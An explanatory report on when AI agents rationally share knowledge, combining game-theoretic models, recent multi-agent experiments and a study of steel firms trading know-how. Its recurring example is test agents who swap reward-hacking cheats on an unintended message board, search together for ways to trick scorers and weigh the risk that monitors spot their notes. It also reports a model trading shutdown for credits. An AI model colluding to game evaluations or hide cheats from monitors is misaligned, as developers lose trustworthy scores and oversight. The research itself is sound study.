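# Instrumental cooperation among AI agents: when sharing knowledge is rational for each of them

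## What instrumental cooperation is and what it means for agents to share a goal

Instrumental cooperation is help that one agent gives another because it expects the help to serve its own goal. Biologists and economists have long used the idea to explain why parties who don't especially care about each other still trade favours, and since the 1980s researchers who build systems of many interacting programs have argued over how far such programs need it. It became a practical matter in 2026, when developers found that AI agents they had meant to keep apart during tests were leaving one another advice, files and ways to cheat. Whether agents will do this again, whom they will help and how much they will give up to do so depend on why they did it.

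An AI agent here is a language model that works in a loop. It reads the state of a task, runs a command or writes a message, reads the result and continues. To measure a model, a developer starts many agents at once. Each gets a run, which is one attempt at one task with limited time, steps or text. An automated program called a scorer then decides whether the attempt passed. Scorers have flaws, and reward hacking is exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing score instead of doing the task as intended. A cheat is one such act. In this report, an agent has a goal if its choices tend towards some result, whatever happens inside the model.

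Suppose agent A's task is to break into a practice program through one particular flaw. After hours of work, A has concluded that the flaw leads nowhere. In a folder that several runs happen to share, it finds a note from agent B, which is also stuck, asking whether anybody knows how the scorer checks an answer. A has worked out part of that, but replying would use up a few of its remaining steps. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a similar real case, a message board (a place where agents leave messages and files for one another) that the agents' developers did not intend. It began in July 2026, when a stuck OpenAI test agent asked for ideas.

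### Common outcomes and parallel goals

The phrase "the two agents have the same goal" can describe two situations, which give A quite different reasons to reply.

Suppose the developer has put A and B on the same job and will count it as done for both if either one finishes it. The agents then have a common outcome, meaning a single result that they all want. A's reply is worth sending if it raises the chance that either agent finishes the job by more than the steps A loses by writing it lower that chance. A does not need to trust B to return the favour, or ever hear from B again.

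When each agent has its own task and its own score, the two have parallel goals. Both aim to "pass my task", but "my" refers to a different task for each, as it would for two strangers taking a driving test on the same morning. B's pass adds nothing to A's score, and replying to B uses up some of A's steps. A therefore has a reason to answer only if it gets something in return, such as information it lacks or a greater willingness from B to answer later questions. Help given in return for help received or expected is called reciprocity. Its value to A depends on the continuation probability, w, which is the chance that the two will have another occasion to help each other. (The next section gives the exact conditions.) If A's run is about to end, w is close to zero and B's goodwill is worth almost nothing to A. B may also free-ride, which means taking the reply and never contributing anything.

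Shared and parallel goals are easy to confuse because agents with parallel goals often need the same means. Wijk and colleagues write that the July agents with impossible tasks had a common objective, which was to find a general way to trick the scorer. This report would call their goals parallel, because each agent was seeking its own passing score and a cheat that worked everywhere would have helped them all. While no agent has such a cheat, searching for it together can benefit every agent. Once one agent has a working cheat, it gains nothing further by telling the others, so if it does tell them, it must have some other reason.

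Multi-agent theory drew nearly the same distinction long before language models. *DEPINT* (Sichman, 1998), a simulation of agents that form coalitions, starts from a "Principle of Non-Benevolence", under which nobody may presume that an agent will help, and each agent decides for itself. Agents have a reason to help when they depend on each other. One agent depends on another if the other can further or block one of its goals. If two agents depend on each other for the same goal, the dependence is mutual and leads to cooperation, whereas if the goals are different, it is reciprocal and leads to exchange. Sichman's agents prefer partners with whom the dependence is mutual, because they then don't have to get a favour returned.

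The worked example is set in a research laboratory. A telecommunications expert has to review a paper on signal processing, and a signal-processing expert has to review one on telecommunications. Each can do the other's review, so they swap. A third researcher needs somebody to typeset a paper. Both experts could do it, but the third researcher has no skill that either of them needs. Sichman calls this unilateral dependence, and under the model the experts have no reason to help. If A and B have parallel goals and B knows nothing useful, B is in the third researcher's position. Sichman also assumes that agents never deliberately pass on false information. A has no such guarantee about B, so even if B promises something in return, the promise is worth less to A than the thing promised.

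### What it costs to give knowledge away

If A gives B money or computing time, A has less left to use. Knowledge is non-rival, meaning that the giver can still use it after sharing it. A understands the scorer as well after the reply as before. A small chance of a return may therefore be enough to justify sharing knowledge, though it would never justify handing over half a budget.

Sharing must still be worth the effort it takes. Mohamed and Huhns, in *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm* (2001), imagine query agents that search the web for their users and freely share what they find, so that other agents with similar questions need not repeat the search. They point out that such an agent may have used considerable resources to get its answer and may need more to share it. A should weigh only the resources needed for sharing, because those it used to get the answer are gone whether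 or not it shares. Sharing often takes only a line or two of text, but even that can matter near the end of a run, when the same few steps might have finished A's own task.

A note about a cheat also exposes the agent that writes it, because the note is evidence that a developer or an automated monitor may find. Sharing the cheat can harm A even if nobody traces the note to it. A still knows about the flaw in the scorer after telling others, but the more agents use the flaw, the sooner someone is likely to notice and repair it, making A's knowledge useless.

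The main disadvantage of helping is probably rivalry loss, which is what an agent loses because the agent it helped did better. With a fixed pass mark, there is no rivalry loss because B's passing doesn't change A's score. If the developer keeps only the best-scoring agent, A may lose everything by giving B a useful reply. Mohamed and Huhns recognize this limit, writing that a business agent that needs the best deal on a contract will not help its competitors, and that benevolence may not suit systems whose members compete for the same goal, such as money or power. In that usage, agents have "the same goal" when one's success prevents the other's, which is nearly the opposite of sharing a common outcome.

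### Four reasons for the same reply

If A does reply, an observer who sees only the reply learns little about A's motive. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) uses the word cooperation for actions that support joint or collective outcomes, which is sensible for comparing what people and machines do in groups. But this definition leaves the motive open, and A's next move depends on it. A may have replied for its own advantage, out of concern for B, because its instructions or training push it to answer requests, or because it treats the whole group of agents as itself.

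Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, describe how an experimenter could tell such motives apart. To test whether A helps B for some advantage, the experimenter can remove the advantage and see whether A stops helping. If A expects a later favour, A should stop once told that B will never learn who replied. If A helps because the two share an outcome, that news should change nothing. To test for this second motive, the experimenter has to set the two rewards against each other, so that B's success lowers A's reward. Perrault and Wilder's own example is an agent that cooperates with a copy of itself. If it cooperates because copies share its goals, it should stop once their interests diverge, whereas an agent that values its group's success for its own sake should continue.

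One experiment tested some of these ideas on current models in a simulated economy, where each model instance earns credits to pay for its own upkeep and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. When told that future partners would see its choices, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave more weight to its partner's credits, which suggests that part of its help was a bid for reputation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was about equally generous whether or not it was told this.

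An agent may also treat the group as itself, counting another agent's success as its own whatever the rules are. This motive is easy to confuse with a common outcome, in which the developer's rules make B's success count for A. *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, a post about the July agents, notes that they called their collective a "swarm" and suggests that an agent which identifies as part of a swarm may put the swarm's interests first, even where its own task gains nothing. A commenter replied that the agents were more likely trading favors. The author allowed that both could be true and pointed to one agent's reasoning: "help peer. But our task doesn't benefit. Yet collective may yield generic route". The last thought is instrumental, but "help peer" could come from almost any motive.

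One way to test whether an agent cooperates for reasons beyond its incentives is to change only the words that describe its partner. Perrault and Wilder told GPT-5.6 Sol that another instance had the same weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the same context as itself, and called that instance either its "continuation" or its "fork". The incentives were identical. Sol accepted its own shutdown at a high rate when this earned 10,000 credits for a continuation, but almost never when it earned them for a fork. Sol would also let the continuation shut down in exchange for 100 extra credits of its own. Perrault and Wilder class this pattern as regard for others that grows with closeness. It looks at least as much like Sol treating the two instances' credits as shared, because simple concern for the continuation would not lead Sol to let it shut down for 100 credits. Sol's willingness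 to do so is weaker evidence, though, because it also let one less closely related kind of partner shut down at a high rate. If Sol had treated the continuation and the fork alike, the test would have been inconclusive, since Sol might have cared about both equally.

Concern for the other agent has its fullest treatment in Mohamed and Huhns. Their standard case is a mattress lying in the road. Every driver can steer round it at a small cost in time, and a benevolent driver stops, at a larger cost, and drags it away for the sake of those behind. They call an agent benevolent if it meets four conditions:

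- It helps voluntarily, without a command.
- It intends the help to benefit the society it belongs to.
- It expects no immediate reward. An agent that does is "instrumental, not benevolent".
- It helps in the course of pursuing its own goal, in a way that neither prevents nor advances that goal.

The word "immediate" matters in the third condition because Mohamed and Huhns defend benevolence as rational on the grounds that a thriving society benefits all its members and that one kind act encourages others. An agent that cleared mattresses for those reasons would be cooperating instrumentally, with a slow and diffuse return. Their position and Sichman's still lead to different predictions for A. If B can offer nothing, A stays silent under Sichman's account but replies under Mohamed and Huhns's, as long as it has steps to spare.

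Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, put language-model agents in that position. Two agents have separate coding tasks and no shared reward. One needs a change to a file that only the other may edit, and the file's owner needs nothing in return, then or later. A reviewer is supposed to handle such changes but has stopped responding. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in both roles and a budget of 15 turns per task, the owner made the change on 86% of tasks. Choudhury and colleagues note that this is hard to reconcile with the Principle of Non-Benevolence. When they cut the owner's budget to eight turns, the rate fell to 43%. At four turns the owner stopped making the change, though it still passed 98% of its own tasks. The drivers in Mohamed and Huhns's simulation likewise leave the mattress where it is once they are running late. Helping less when time or turns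 are short therefore doesn't prove that an agent was after a return, because the file's owner had no return to gain.

In the same experiment, owners with only four turns had stopped helping unprompted, but when told to help where possible, they made the change on 87% of tasks. They had therefore been able to help all along, and the explicit instruction outweighed the pressure of having so few turns. A habit from training is much harder than an instruction to distinguish from concern. Models learn from many examples to do what a message asks, and an owner that sees a request may simply act on it. The experiment's main runs, which covered four models, offer some evidence of such a habit. In about half of the favours, the request had gone only to the reviewer and the owner stepped in unasked, but no owner ever helped without seeing some request. Concern should sometimes lead an owner to help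 before anyone asks, though an owner that had seen no request had little way of knowing that anyone was stuck.

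## When sharing knowledge pays the agent that shares

Suppose A cares only about passing its own task and does not act out of habit. Whether it should answer B's note then depends on a few quantities, most of which A could roughly estimate.

### Repeated exchange

Suppose that replying lowers A's chance of passing by c percentage points and raises B's by b. For a reply that takes a few steps, c might be 1 and b might be 10. If the two never meet again, replying only lowers A's chance of passing, so A should stay silent.

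Now suppose they keep meeting, each time on new tasks, and that at every meeting each of them knows something the other needs. After each meeting there is a chance w of another. B helps for as long as A does, and stops for good the first time A refuses. Counting the present meeting, A can expect 1/(1 − w) meetings in all, which is two when w is 0.5 and ten when w is 0.9. If A always helps, it nets b − c each time, for a total of (b − c)/(1 − w). If it refuses, it takes B's help this once, worth b, and gets nothing afterwards. So helping is at least as good when

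(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b.

Multiplying out gives b − c ≥ b − wb, and hence wb ≥ c, or

w ≥ c/b.

The condition wb ≥ c compares the c that A gives up now with a chance w of getting b back later. With c = 1 and b = 10, w must be at least 0.1. At w = 0.1, helping and refusing both bring A 10 points, while at w = 0.5 helping brings 18 and refusing still brings 10.

With a threshold of 0.1, A should answer even if there is a nine in ten chance that the two will never deal with each other again. The threshold is this low because answering takes little from A. If B had asked for half of A's remaining budget, a loss to A of eight points, w would have to reach 0.8.

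The idea comes from biology. Trivers (1971), in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism*, modelled how natural selection could favour animals that give up something to help others who return the help, and could work against cheats that take help and give none. He applied the model to cleaning symbioses, the warning cries of birds and human favours. Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, treated the problem as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better in each round by refusing to help, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both help than if both refuse. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the rule in the form used here: direct reciprocity can lead to the evolution of cooperation only if w exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit. The same threshold applies to A's choice, although Nowak's rule is about which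 habits spread through a population.

Rivalry raises the threshold. Suppose the developer ranks the agents, so that A loses three points whenever its help gives B ten. This loss, r, adds to A's loss from replying, c, so the chance of a future meeting, w, must be at least (c + r)/b, or 0.4 with these numbers. Once r reaches nine, no chance of a future meeting is high enough. If A and B are the only contestants for a single prize, B's gain of ten points lowers A's chance of winning by the same amount, and A can't gain from the exchange. With fifty contestants, B's gain is spread as a loss across 49 rivals, so a private message to B loses A only about 0.2 points and the threshold is 0.12. But a post that all the rivals can read may eliminate A's chance of winning.

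When the shared knowledge is a cheat, c also has to include the risk of losing it. If A can pass only by exploiting a flaw in the scorer, and a note about the flaw makes it five points more likely that someone fixes it before A can use it, c rises from one point to six and w has to reach 0.6.

All of these thresholds assume that B will stop helping if A refuses. If B answers every request regardless, A does best by asking often and never replying. A also gains nothing by replying if B never answers. Helping B therefore benefits A only when B would otherwise withdraw its help. This is easy to miss because "cooperative" can describe both an agent that returns favours and one that helps everybody.

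But withdrawing too readily also causes problems. B may fail to reply because its run has ended or because it knows nothing useful, and A can't tell either case from a refusal. Nowak describes how, under tit-for-tat (helping at first and then copying the partner's last move), a single accidental refusal starts a long sequence of retaliation. A more generous version overlooks a refusal with probability 1 − c/b, which is nine times in ten for A and B. Forgiving that often is safe only if further meetings are nearly certain. If B forgives with a probability above 1 − c/(wb), A gains by refusing now and then. That limit is eight times in ten at w = 0.5 and zero at w = 0.1.

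### A known last meeting

Test agents often know roughly when their runs will end. Suppose A and B both know that their tenth meeting is the last. At the tenth, neither gains anything by helping, so both refuse. At the ninth, nothing they do can change what happens at the tenth, so they refuse again, and the same reasoning carries back to the first meeting. Game theorists call this backward induction. Two agents who both know the end date, and both know that the other is selfish and reasons correctly, never help each other, however large b is.

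In experiments with a fixed number of rounds, however, people commonly cooperate for a while and end up with more than the argument implies they would. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that selfish players can rationally do this if one of them has a small doubt about the other.

In their main model, A thinks there is a 10% chance that B can only play tit-for-tat. B is in fact selfish and free to do as it likes. If B refuses A after A has helped, A learns that B is selfish, and by backward induction both then refuse for the rest of the series. A refusal therefore gives B one round's gain and ends the exchange. If B imitates tit-for-tat instead, A remains unsure and keeps helping. With c = 1 and b = 10, the proof by Kreps and colleagues implies that B will certainly keep imitating tit-for-tat while 29 or more meetings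 remain, however long the series is. If A and B know that they will meet exactly 1,000 times, they help each other through roughly the first 970 meetings, at least in any equilibrium that isn't worse for both than some other.

It is less clear how much reassurance this gives for short runs. If the chance that B is a tit-for-tat player is only 1%, the figure of 29 rises to 269. If A and B will meet only ten times, A must put that chance above one in three for the proof to guarantee even B's first reply. The guarantee is loose, though, and cooperation probably lasts longer than it implies. Kreps and colleagues give an example in which one player is certain to play tit-for-tat. The other player would refuse only in the last round, but the formula allows for refusals in the last ten.

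Whether doubt supports cooperation also depends on what the players suspect and whether both suspect it. In a second model, a player may suspect that the other enjoys helping when it receives help. If both players suspect this, they may cooperate until near the end, but refusing throughout is also an equilibrium. If only one does, they never cooperate. Suspecting that B helps everybody doesn't support cooperation either, because A then has no reason to help B in return. The file owners in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment made changes for partners that could give nothing back, so an agent that knew their habits would take the help and save its own steps by not returning it.

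Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model in experiments and found that it appeared to predict behaviour well. Doubt about the end date can support cooperation in a similar way to doubt about the partner. Neyman, in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved that cooperation becomes possible even when both players always know the number of rounds to within one, and nearly always know it exactly, provided that the number isn't quite common knowledge. A number is common knowledge when both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

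A and B are normally much less certain than that. A may know how many steps it has left but not how many B has, or whether B is still running. Strict backward induction therefore rarely applies to such agents. The ordinary threshold applies instead, with w falling as the budget runs out. A trader in A's position should keep answering until the chance of another exchange drops below one in ten.

### Searching together

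Agents that are all stuck can also pool a search. Suppose fifty agents each have a task they can't otherwise pass, and a single general method would let them all pass. Each agent that searches has an independent 2% chance of finding it. If all fifty search and share what they find, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Joining the pool therefore raises an agent's chance of passing from 2% to about 64%.

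However, an agent gets nearly all of this benefit without searching. If it drops out, the other 49 still succeed 63% of the time, so its own search raises its chance of success by only about 0.7 percentage points. If searching also lowers that chance by one point, perhaps because the same steps might have completed its task some other way, the agent does better to wait for the others' results. The group loses far more than that agent saves, because the chance of success falls by 0.7 points for each of the fifty, about 37 points in all.

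Some agents may still search despite free-riding, because each agent that drops out makes the remaining searches more valuable. If an agent gives up one point to search, agents stop dropping out when 35 are left, and the chance of success settles at about 51%. If it must give up more than two points, no one searches, because even an agent that expects nobody else to search would lose by trying. Yet the first search alone would have been worth two points to each of fifty agents. This problem disappears when the agents have a common outcome, because an agent's search and the other uses of its steps then count towards the same result, and the agent picks whichever adds most.

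The 64% figure also depends on whoever finds the method telling the rest, which is a separate decision from searching. If only half of the finders would tell, an agent's chance of getting the method drops to 40%. Its own search is then worth more to it, about 1.2 points, because it can rely less on the others.

Economists study this problem as strategic experimentation. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, extended the two-armed bandit, a standard model of choosing between two options while learning about them by trying them, to many players who can watch one another's trials. Information becomes a public good, and players free-ride on it. Bolton and Harris also found an opposing encouragement effect. If A expects others to experiment later, it has a reason to experiment more now, because early results bring forward the others' extra information. For the same reason,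 A may benefit from posting a half-finished idea about the scorer if that gets three other agents working on it while A still has steps left to use what they find.

The encouragement effect may be weak when agents search for a cheat. In later models, a single success proves that the risky option is good, and every failure makes all the players more pessimistic about it. In the symmetric equilibrium of these models, the encouragement effect vanishes, and the whole group experiments no more than one player would alone. A search for a flaw that may not exist looks much like this case, because each failed attempt is evidence to every agent that there is nothing to find.

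The most doubtful assumption behind the 64% is that the searches are independent. Developers usually start many copies of the same model. Copies have the same training, so they are likely to think of the same ideas first and overlook the same things. If all fifty try the same approach, the chance of success is 2%, the same as for a single search. If they try five distinct approaches, it is just under 10%. A real group's chance falls between 2% and 64%, depending on how random the models' choices are and how different their tasks are.

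The overlap changes what is worth sharing. A copy of A already has whatever A knew from training, so A can only tell it what A has learned during its own run. A list of failed attempts may be the most valuable part of that, since it lets the next copy start somewhere else, so less of the search is duplicated. Writing the list also takes little effort once A has done the work. But if a test would ruin A's own task, a purely selfish agent that still has a fair chance of passing would not give up that chance to raise the pool's prospects by a point or two.

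### Believing what others share

B gets its ten points only if A's reply is true and B acts on it. A can lie as easily as it can tell the truth, so B has to consider what A would gain by lying.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who sends a message to a less informed receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel found that the sender in effect divides the possibilities into ranges and reports only which range the truth lies in. The more similar their preferences are, the more informative the sender's messages can be.

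Suppose A knows how many of B's next 100 steps B should spend on one approach, and B considers every number from 0 to 100 equally likely. A wants B to spend ten steps more than is best for B, because A will learn from the results. If A named an exact number, B would expect it to be ten too high and subtract ten. A would foresee this and add another ten, and soon the numbers would carry no information. A vaguer report can still inform B. A sends either "less than 30" or "30 or more", and B spends 15 steps or 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the right number is exactly 30, A wants B to spend 40, which is 25 away from both 15 and 65, so A has no reason to misreport in either direction. With this conflict of interest, A can use at most two ranges. If A wanted only one step more than B, it could use as many as seven. If it wanted 25 steps more, its messages would carry no information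 and B should ignore them.

When the agents share a common outcome, B can generally trust what A says, because A wants B to act on the truth. Under a fixed pass mark, A doesn't care whether B passes, so it has no reason to lie but also little reason to be careful. When the agents compete for a place, A gains if B wastes its steps, so advice that takes A no effort to give is worth very little to B. Rivalry therefore makes honest help more harmful to the agent giving it and harder for the other agent to believe.

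An agent can check much of what other agents tell it. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory of direct communication into two approaches. In one, the information is verifiable, so agents can withhold it but cannot lie. In the other, which includes Crawford and Sobel's model, nobody can verify it. A claim that a method works is close to the verifiable kind, because B can try the method on its own task, and a false note wastes only the steps B takes to find out. A claim that a method fails is much harder to check, because its purpose is to save B from trying the method. Copies therefore have to take lists of failures on trust more than other messages, even though these lists are what they most need from one another.

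Agents have less reason to share when they doubt the replies they will get in return. If only one reply in four is true and useful, a reply is worth 2.5 points on average instead of ten, and with c = 1 the two agents need a continuation probability of 0.4 instead of 0.1. Many wrong guesses on the board can therefore stop agents from trading, even if every guess was honest.

### Substitutes for meeting again

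Two agents that will never meet again may still have a reason to deal fairly with each other, because others who see how A treated B can treat A accordingly. Nowak also gives a rule for this indirect kind of help, which can evolve only if q, the probability of knowing another's reputation, exceeds c/b. For A, c/b is one in ten, so those an agent deals with must know its reputation more than one time in ten. On a message board, this requires agents to keep the same name from one post to the next and readers to check those names.

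Cooperation based on reputation can also collapse abruptly. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which news of a refusal spreads through a social network and other players then refuse the offender. As conditions gradually change, the set of players that can sustain cooperation jumps from everybody to nobody. If AI agents behave similarly, an experimenter who sees steady cooperation at one value of w or q can't assume that a slightly lower value would reduce it only slightly.

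Two other arrangements, mediators and contracts, need neither a second meeting nor a reputation. With a mediator, A and B may each hand the decision to a third party whose plan is public. If both do, the mediator has both share; if only one does, that agent keeps its knowledge. A therefore never loses by handing over the decision, and may gain nine points. A folder that opened only to agents that had added a finding of their own would have the same effect without negotiation. With a contract, the agents agree on payments that depend on what each does. If an agent that withholds knowledge must give two points to the other agent, A gains one point by withholding but loses two. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, gives the example of roommates who agree that whoever leaves a mess pays for the next cleaning.

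*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves one theorem that covers all of these arrangements. Suppose selfish players in a one-off situation settle on an outcome because none of them can gain by changing course alone, but every one of them would prefer another outcome. Repetition, reputation, a mediator or a contract can each make the preferred outcome stable, meaning that no player can gain at any point by departing from the plan that leads to it. For repetition and reputation, the chance of further rounds must be high enough. The proof gives the players a plan for reaching the better outcome and a threat to return to the worse one if anybody departs from the plan.

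The four arrangements make cooperation between A and B possible but don't ensure it, because refusing throughout remains stable under each of them. The theorem also applies only if there is an outcome that all the players prefer. If A's rivalry loss is greater than b − c, mutual sharing leaves both agents worse off than mutual silence, so the theorem gives them no reason to share.

In the theorem the four arrangements are equally good. In practice the language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested used some of them much better than others. The tests had six models or model settings from 2024 and 2025, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, play four standard games against one another, with instructions to maximize their own points. On a scale where 0 means that everybody refuses and 1 that everybody cooperates fully, the average results were:

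| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record and the records of its past partners | 0.23 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 0.32 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

Reputation's poor showing is odd, because in principle the fuller record should help by letting an agent tell a partner that refused a free-rider from one that refused a helper. Tewolde suggests that the models found the histories hard to interpret, whereas a contract states what each choice will cost. This fits the models' reasoning, in which uncertainty about the other players' intentions came up far more often under reputation than under any other arrangement. Tewolde also warns that the ranking applies to these particular versions of the arrangements. The reputation games, for instance, gave the models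 no way to agree on what should count as bad behaviour.

Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it made no difference to how well repetition worked. This is consistent with the inequality w ≥ c/b. Helping in their game takes one point from the helper and gives the partner two, so the threshold is 0.5, and all the values they tried lie above it. Testing the inequality would require values below 0.5. The results for reputation are harder to reconcile with the theory, since there a lower chance of further rounds went with more cooperation.

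Contracts did well in the games, but they are probably the least available of these arrangements for test agents on an unplanned message board, because an agent usually can't transfer part of its score and nobody is there to collect a fine. A mediator has to be trusted by every agent and able to hold agents to the decisions they delegate. Reputation requires only signed messages and memory, so such agents are most likely to have it, although these models handled it worst.

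Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss another arrangement, which suits software better than people. If two programs can read each other's code before they act, each can follow the rule "help if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise refuse". They then help each other even if they meet only once, and neither program's owner gains by substituting a different one. The arrangement fails if the programs differ by even one line. Later designs are more robust, such as a program that simulates its opponent and copies what it does. Conitzer and Oesterheld treat separately the argument that copies should cooperate because they are likely to make the same choice. That argument depends on disputed questions in decision theory, not on a threat to refuse.

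### What to estimate for a group of agents

Judging whether sharing could have benefited the agents in a particular group requires estimates of the following. Rough estimates are often enough, because when messages take few resources to send, the thresholds are so low that only a large error would change the answer.

| Quantity | Where to look for it | How it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of sharing, c | Steps or text spent on the message, plus the risk that sharing ruins the sharer's own use of the knowledge | Raises the w that exchange needs |
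| Gain to the receiver, b | Pass rates of similar agents with and without the message | Lowers the w that exchange needs |
| Reliability of messages | Share that turn out true, and the steps it takes to check one | Scales b down |
| Rivalry loss, r | The scoring rule: fixed pass mark, ranking or single winner | Adds to c, and rules out exchange altogether once it reaches b − c |
| Continuation probability, w | Overlap between runs, budget left, whether messages outlast a run | Must reach (c + r)/b |
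| Response to refusal | Whether agents stop answering those that never answer | Without it, exchange gives no reason to share |
| Value of one more search | Number of searchers, each one's chance of success, how many approaches are really different | Must exceed the cost of searching, or agents free-ride |
| Chance that a finder tells | Findings that appear in agents' own work but never on the board | Sets how much of the pooled chance members really get |
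| Chance of knowing an agent's record, q | Lasting names, signed messages, signs that agents read old posts | Can stand in for w if it exceeds the same ratio of cost to benefit |

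## Steel mills and scientists that share knowledge with rivals

Steel mill engineers used to face A's choice whenever a rival telephoned with a problem. Answering took little effort and might earn a favour, but it also helped a company competing for the same customers. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) asked managers at US steel companies what their engineers did.

### Trading among steel minimills

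The companies ran minimills, which make steel by melting scrap in electric furnaces instead of starting from iron ore. About 40 producers ran some 60 plants, and neighbouring plants often competed. Their engineers traded know-how, the practical skill that comes from running a process. Companies often treated this know-how as a trade secret, and little of it was in print. Engineers who lacked a piece of it had to work it out themselves or ask someone who had it, often a competitor's employee.

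Von Hippel interviewed managers at the four largest producers and at six others chosen at random, mostly by telephone. All ten companies reported that they routinely traded process know-how, sometimes with rivals. Some even trained a competitor's workers for free or sent their own staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. An eleventh company, Quanex, did not trade. Von Hippel added it only because other managers had named it as an exception, so the original ten are the better guide to how common trading was.

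The companies chose their partners carefully. Some shared information with direct competitors, while others tried to avoid doing so but knew that a partner might pass it on. A manager at Bayou Steel said that how much they exchanged depended on what the other side knew. Chaparral let visitors into its plant only if they opened theirs. Quanex said it had nothing to learn from the minimills, and that its real competitors were makers of specialty steel, who normally kept their methods secret.

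Engineers kept no tally of the favours they exchanged. An engineer who took a call answered if the information wasn't vital to the company and the caller seemed likely to be useful one day. The questions showed how much the caller knew, and the caller could test the advice by trying it. The caller then owed a similar favour to that engineer or to someone the engineer referred. Von Hippel thinks the favours roughly balanced over many small exchanges, although single mistakes could be expensive. One company earned an extra $140 a ton for several years from a shape that no other minimill could roll. (For comparison, wire rod, an ordinary product, cost minimills about $284 a ton to make.) The company apparently lost that income when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting, which made its sales department furious.

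The evidence comes from the managers' own accounts. Von Hippel could check who had invented what by asking other companies, but not who had traded with whom. Managers also had some reason to describe leaks as trades. Still, they independently gave detailed and very similar accounts, and most could explain why they dealt with some companies and not others.

### When know-how is worth trading

Von Hippel divides what a firm earns from a piece of know-how into two parts. R is what it earns when its trading partner has the know-how too, and ΔR is the extra it earns as long as the partner doesn't. Suppose two firms each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks, and the two pieces are equally valuable. The table shows what one of the firms earns, with R set at 10.

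| What the firms do | Earnings | If ΔR is 3 | If ΔR is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 2R | 20 | 20 |
| Neither shares | R + ΔR | 13 | 22 |
| This firm takes and gives nothing | 2R + ΔR | 23 | 32 |
| This firm gives and gets nothing | R | 10 | 10 |

When ΔR is 3, both firms do better by trading knowledge than by keeping it to themselves. A firm that shares loses ΔR and its partner gains R, so by the repeated-exchange inequality, sharing is rational only if the chance of dealing again is at least ΔR/R, or 0.3. When ΔR is 12, trading leaves both firms worse off, however often they expect to meet.

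Von Hippel argues that most know-how is more like the case where ΔR is 3, because a competent engineer could work it out with enough time and money. One aerospace engineer was struggling to make a part precisely enough from a new composite material, so he or she called a colleague at a rival firm that had solved the problem, and the colleague explained how. Keeping the secret would have gained the rival little, because the engineer's firm could have found its own solution or gone on making the parts and scrapping many of them.

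The analysis also predicts that trading should stop when exclusive knowledge becomes more valuable. Aerospace engineers described this pattern. They normally exchanged most know-how freely, but when a big government contract was coming up, they stopped sharing anything that might affect who won it. After the award, they resumed trading the same know-how. This is von Hippel's most telling example because the people and the know-how stay the same and only the rivalry changes. However, the evidence comes from interviews, not from a count of exchanges before and after a contract.

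A firm can also trade know-how that it got from somebody else, since the recipient doesn't care who developed it. But partners won't trade for information they already have, so a firm that expects a secret to spread anyway has a reason to trade it quickly, while some of its partners still don't know it.

### Ideas that rivals build by turns

The steel companies traded know-how they had already worked out. Rivals also discuss half-finished ideas, and a rival who shares one may get back a better version of it. Economists have modelled such conversations as a game in which two competitors take turns.

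Suppose firms X and Y make the same product. It costs $100 to make and customers value it at $100, so neither firm earns anything yet. Each firm has 100 customers, 20 of whom would buy from either firm. X has an idea that cuts the cost by $10. Only a firm that has heard the latest version of an idea can improve it, with a 50% chance of success. The first improvement saves $9, the second saves $8.10, and so on, each saving 10% less than the one before.

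A firm keeps the whole saving on the 80 customers it has to itself. On the 20 shared customers, competition pushes the price down to the higher of the two firms' costs, so a firm earns only the amount by which its own cost is lower. One conversation might go like this:

1. X has the $10 idea. Telling Y gives up a $10 advantage on 20 customers, or $200. X can expect the conversation to produce further savings of $8.18 on average, which are worth about $655 on its other 80 customers. X tells Y.
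2. Y finds the $9 improvement. Telling X gives up $180 and brings an expected $589, so Y tells X.
3. X fails to find another improvement and says so. The conversation ends with both firms saving $19 on each unit.

In general, a firm should keep talking as long as pβ ≥ θ, where p is the chance of finding the next improvement, β is the value of each improvement as a fraction of the previous one's value, and θ is the fraction of customers that the firms share. In the example, pβ is 0.45 and θ is 0.2. If the firms shared more than 45 of their 100 customers, X would keep the idea to itself. The condition is the same at every turn because the value of staying ahead shrinks at the same rate as the value of continuing.

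X is honest only because Y needs the real idea to find the next improvement. If Y could do just as well without it, X would do better to lie, since Y wouldn't find out until the conversation was over and X would meanwhile hear all of Y's ideas. But when each idea depends on the last, a lie would keep Y from finding the next improvement, and X would never hear it. So unlike the steel engineers, the firms have a reason to be honest even if they don't expect another conversation.

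Suppose Y can also talk to a third firm, Z, with which it shares another 20 customers. The latest version of the idea contains all the earlier ones, so Y must give Z all of them in the hope of one more improvement. With two ideas, Y would give up $380 and could expect $589 in return, so it would talk. With three, it would give up $542 and could expect $530, so it would keep quiet.

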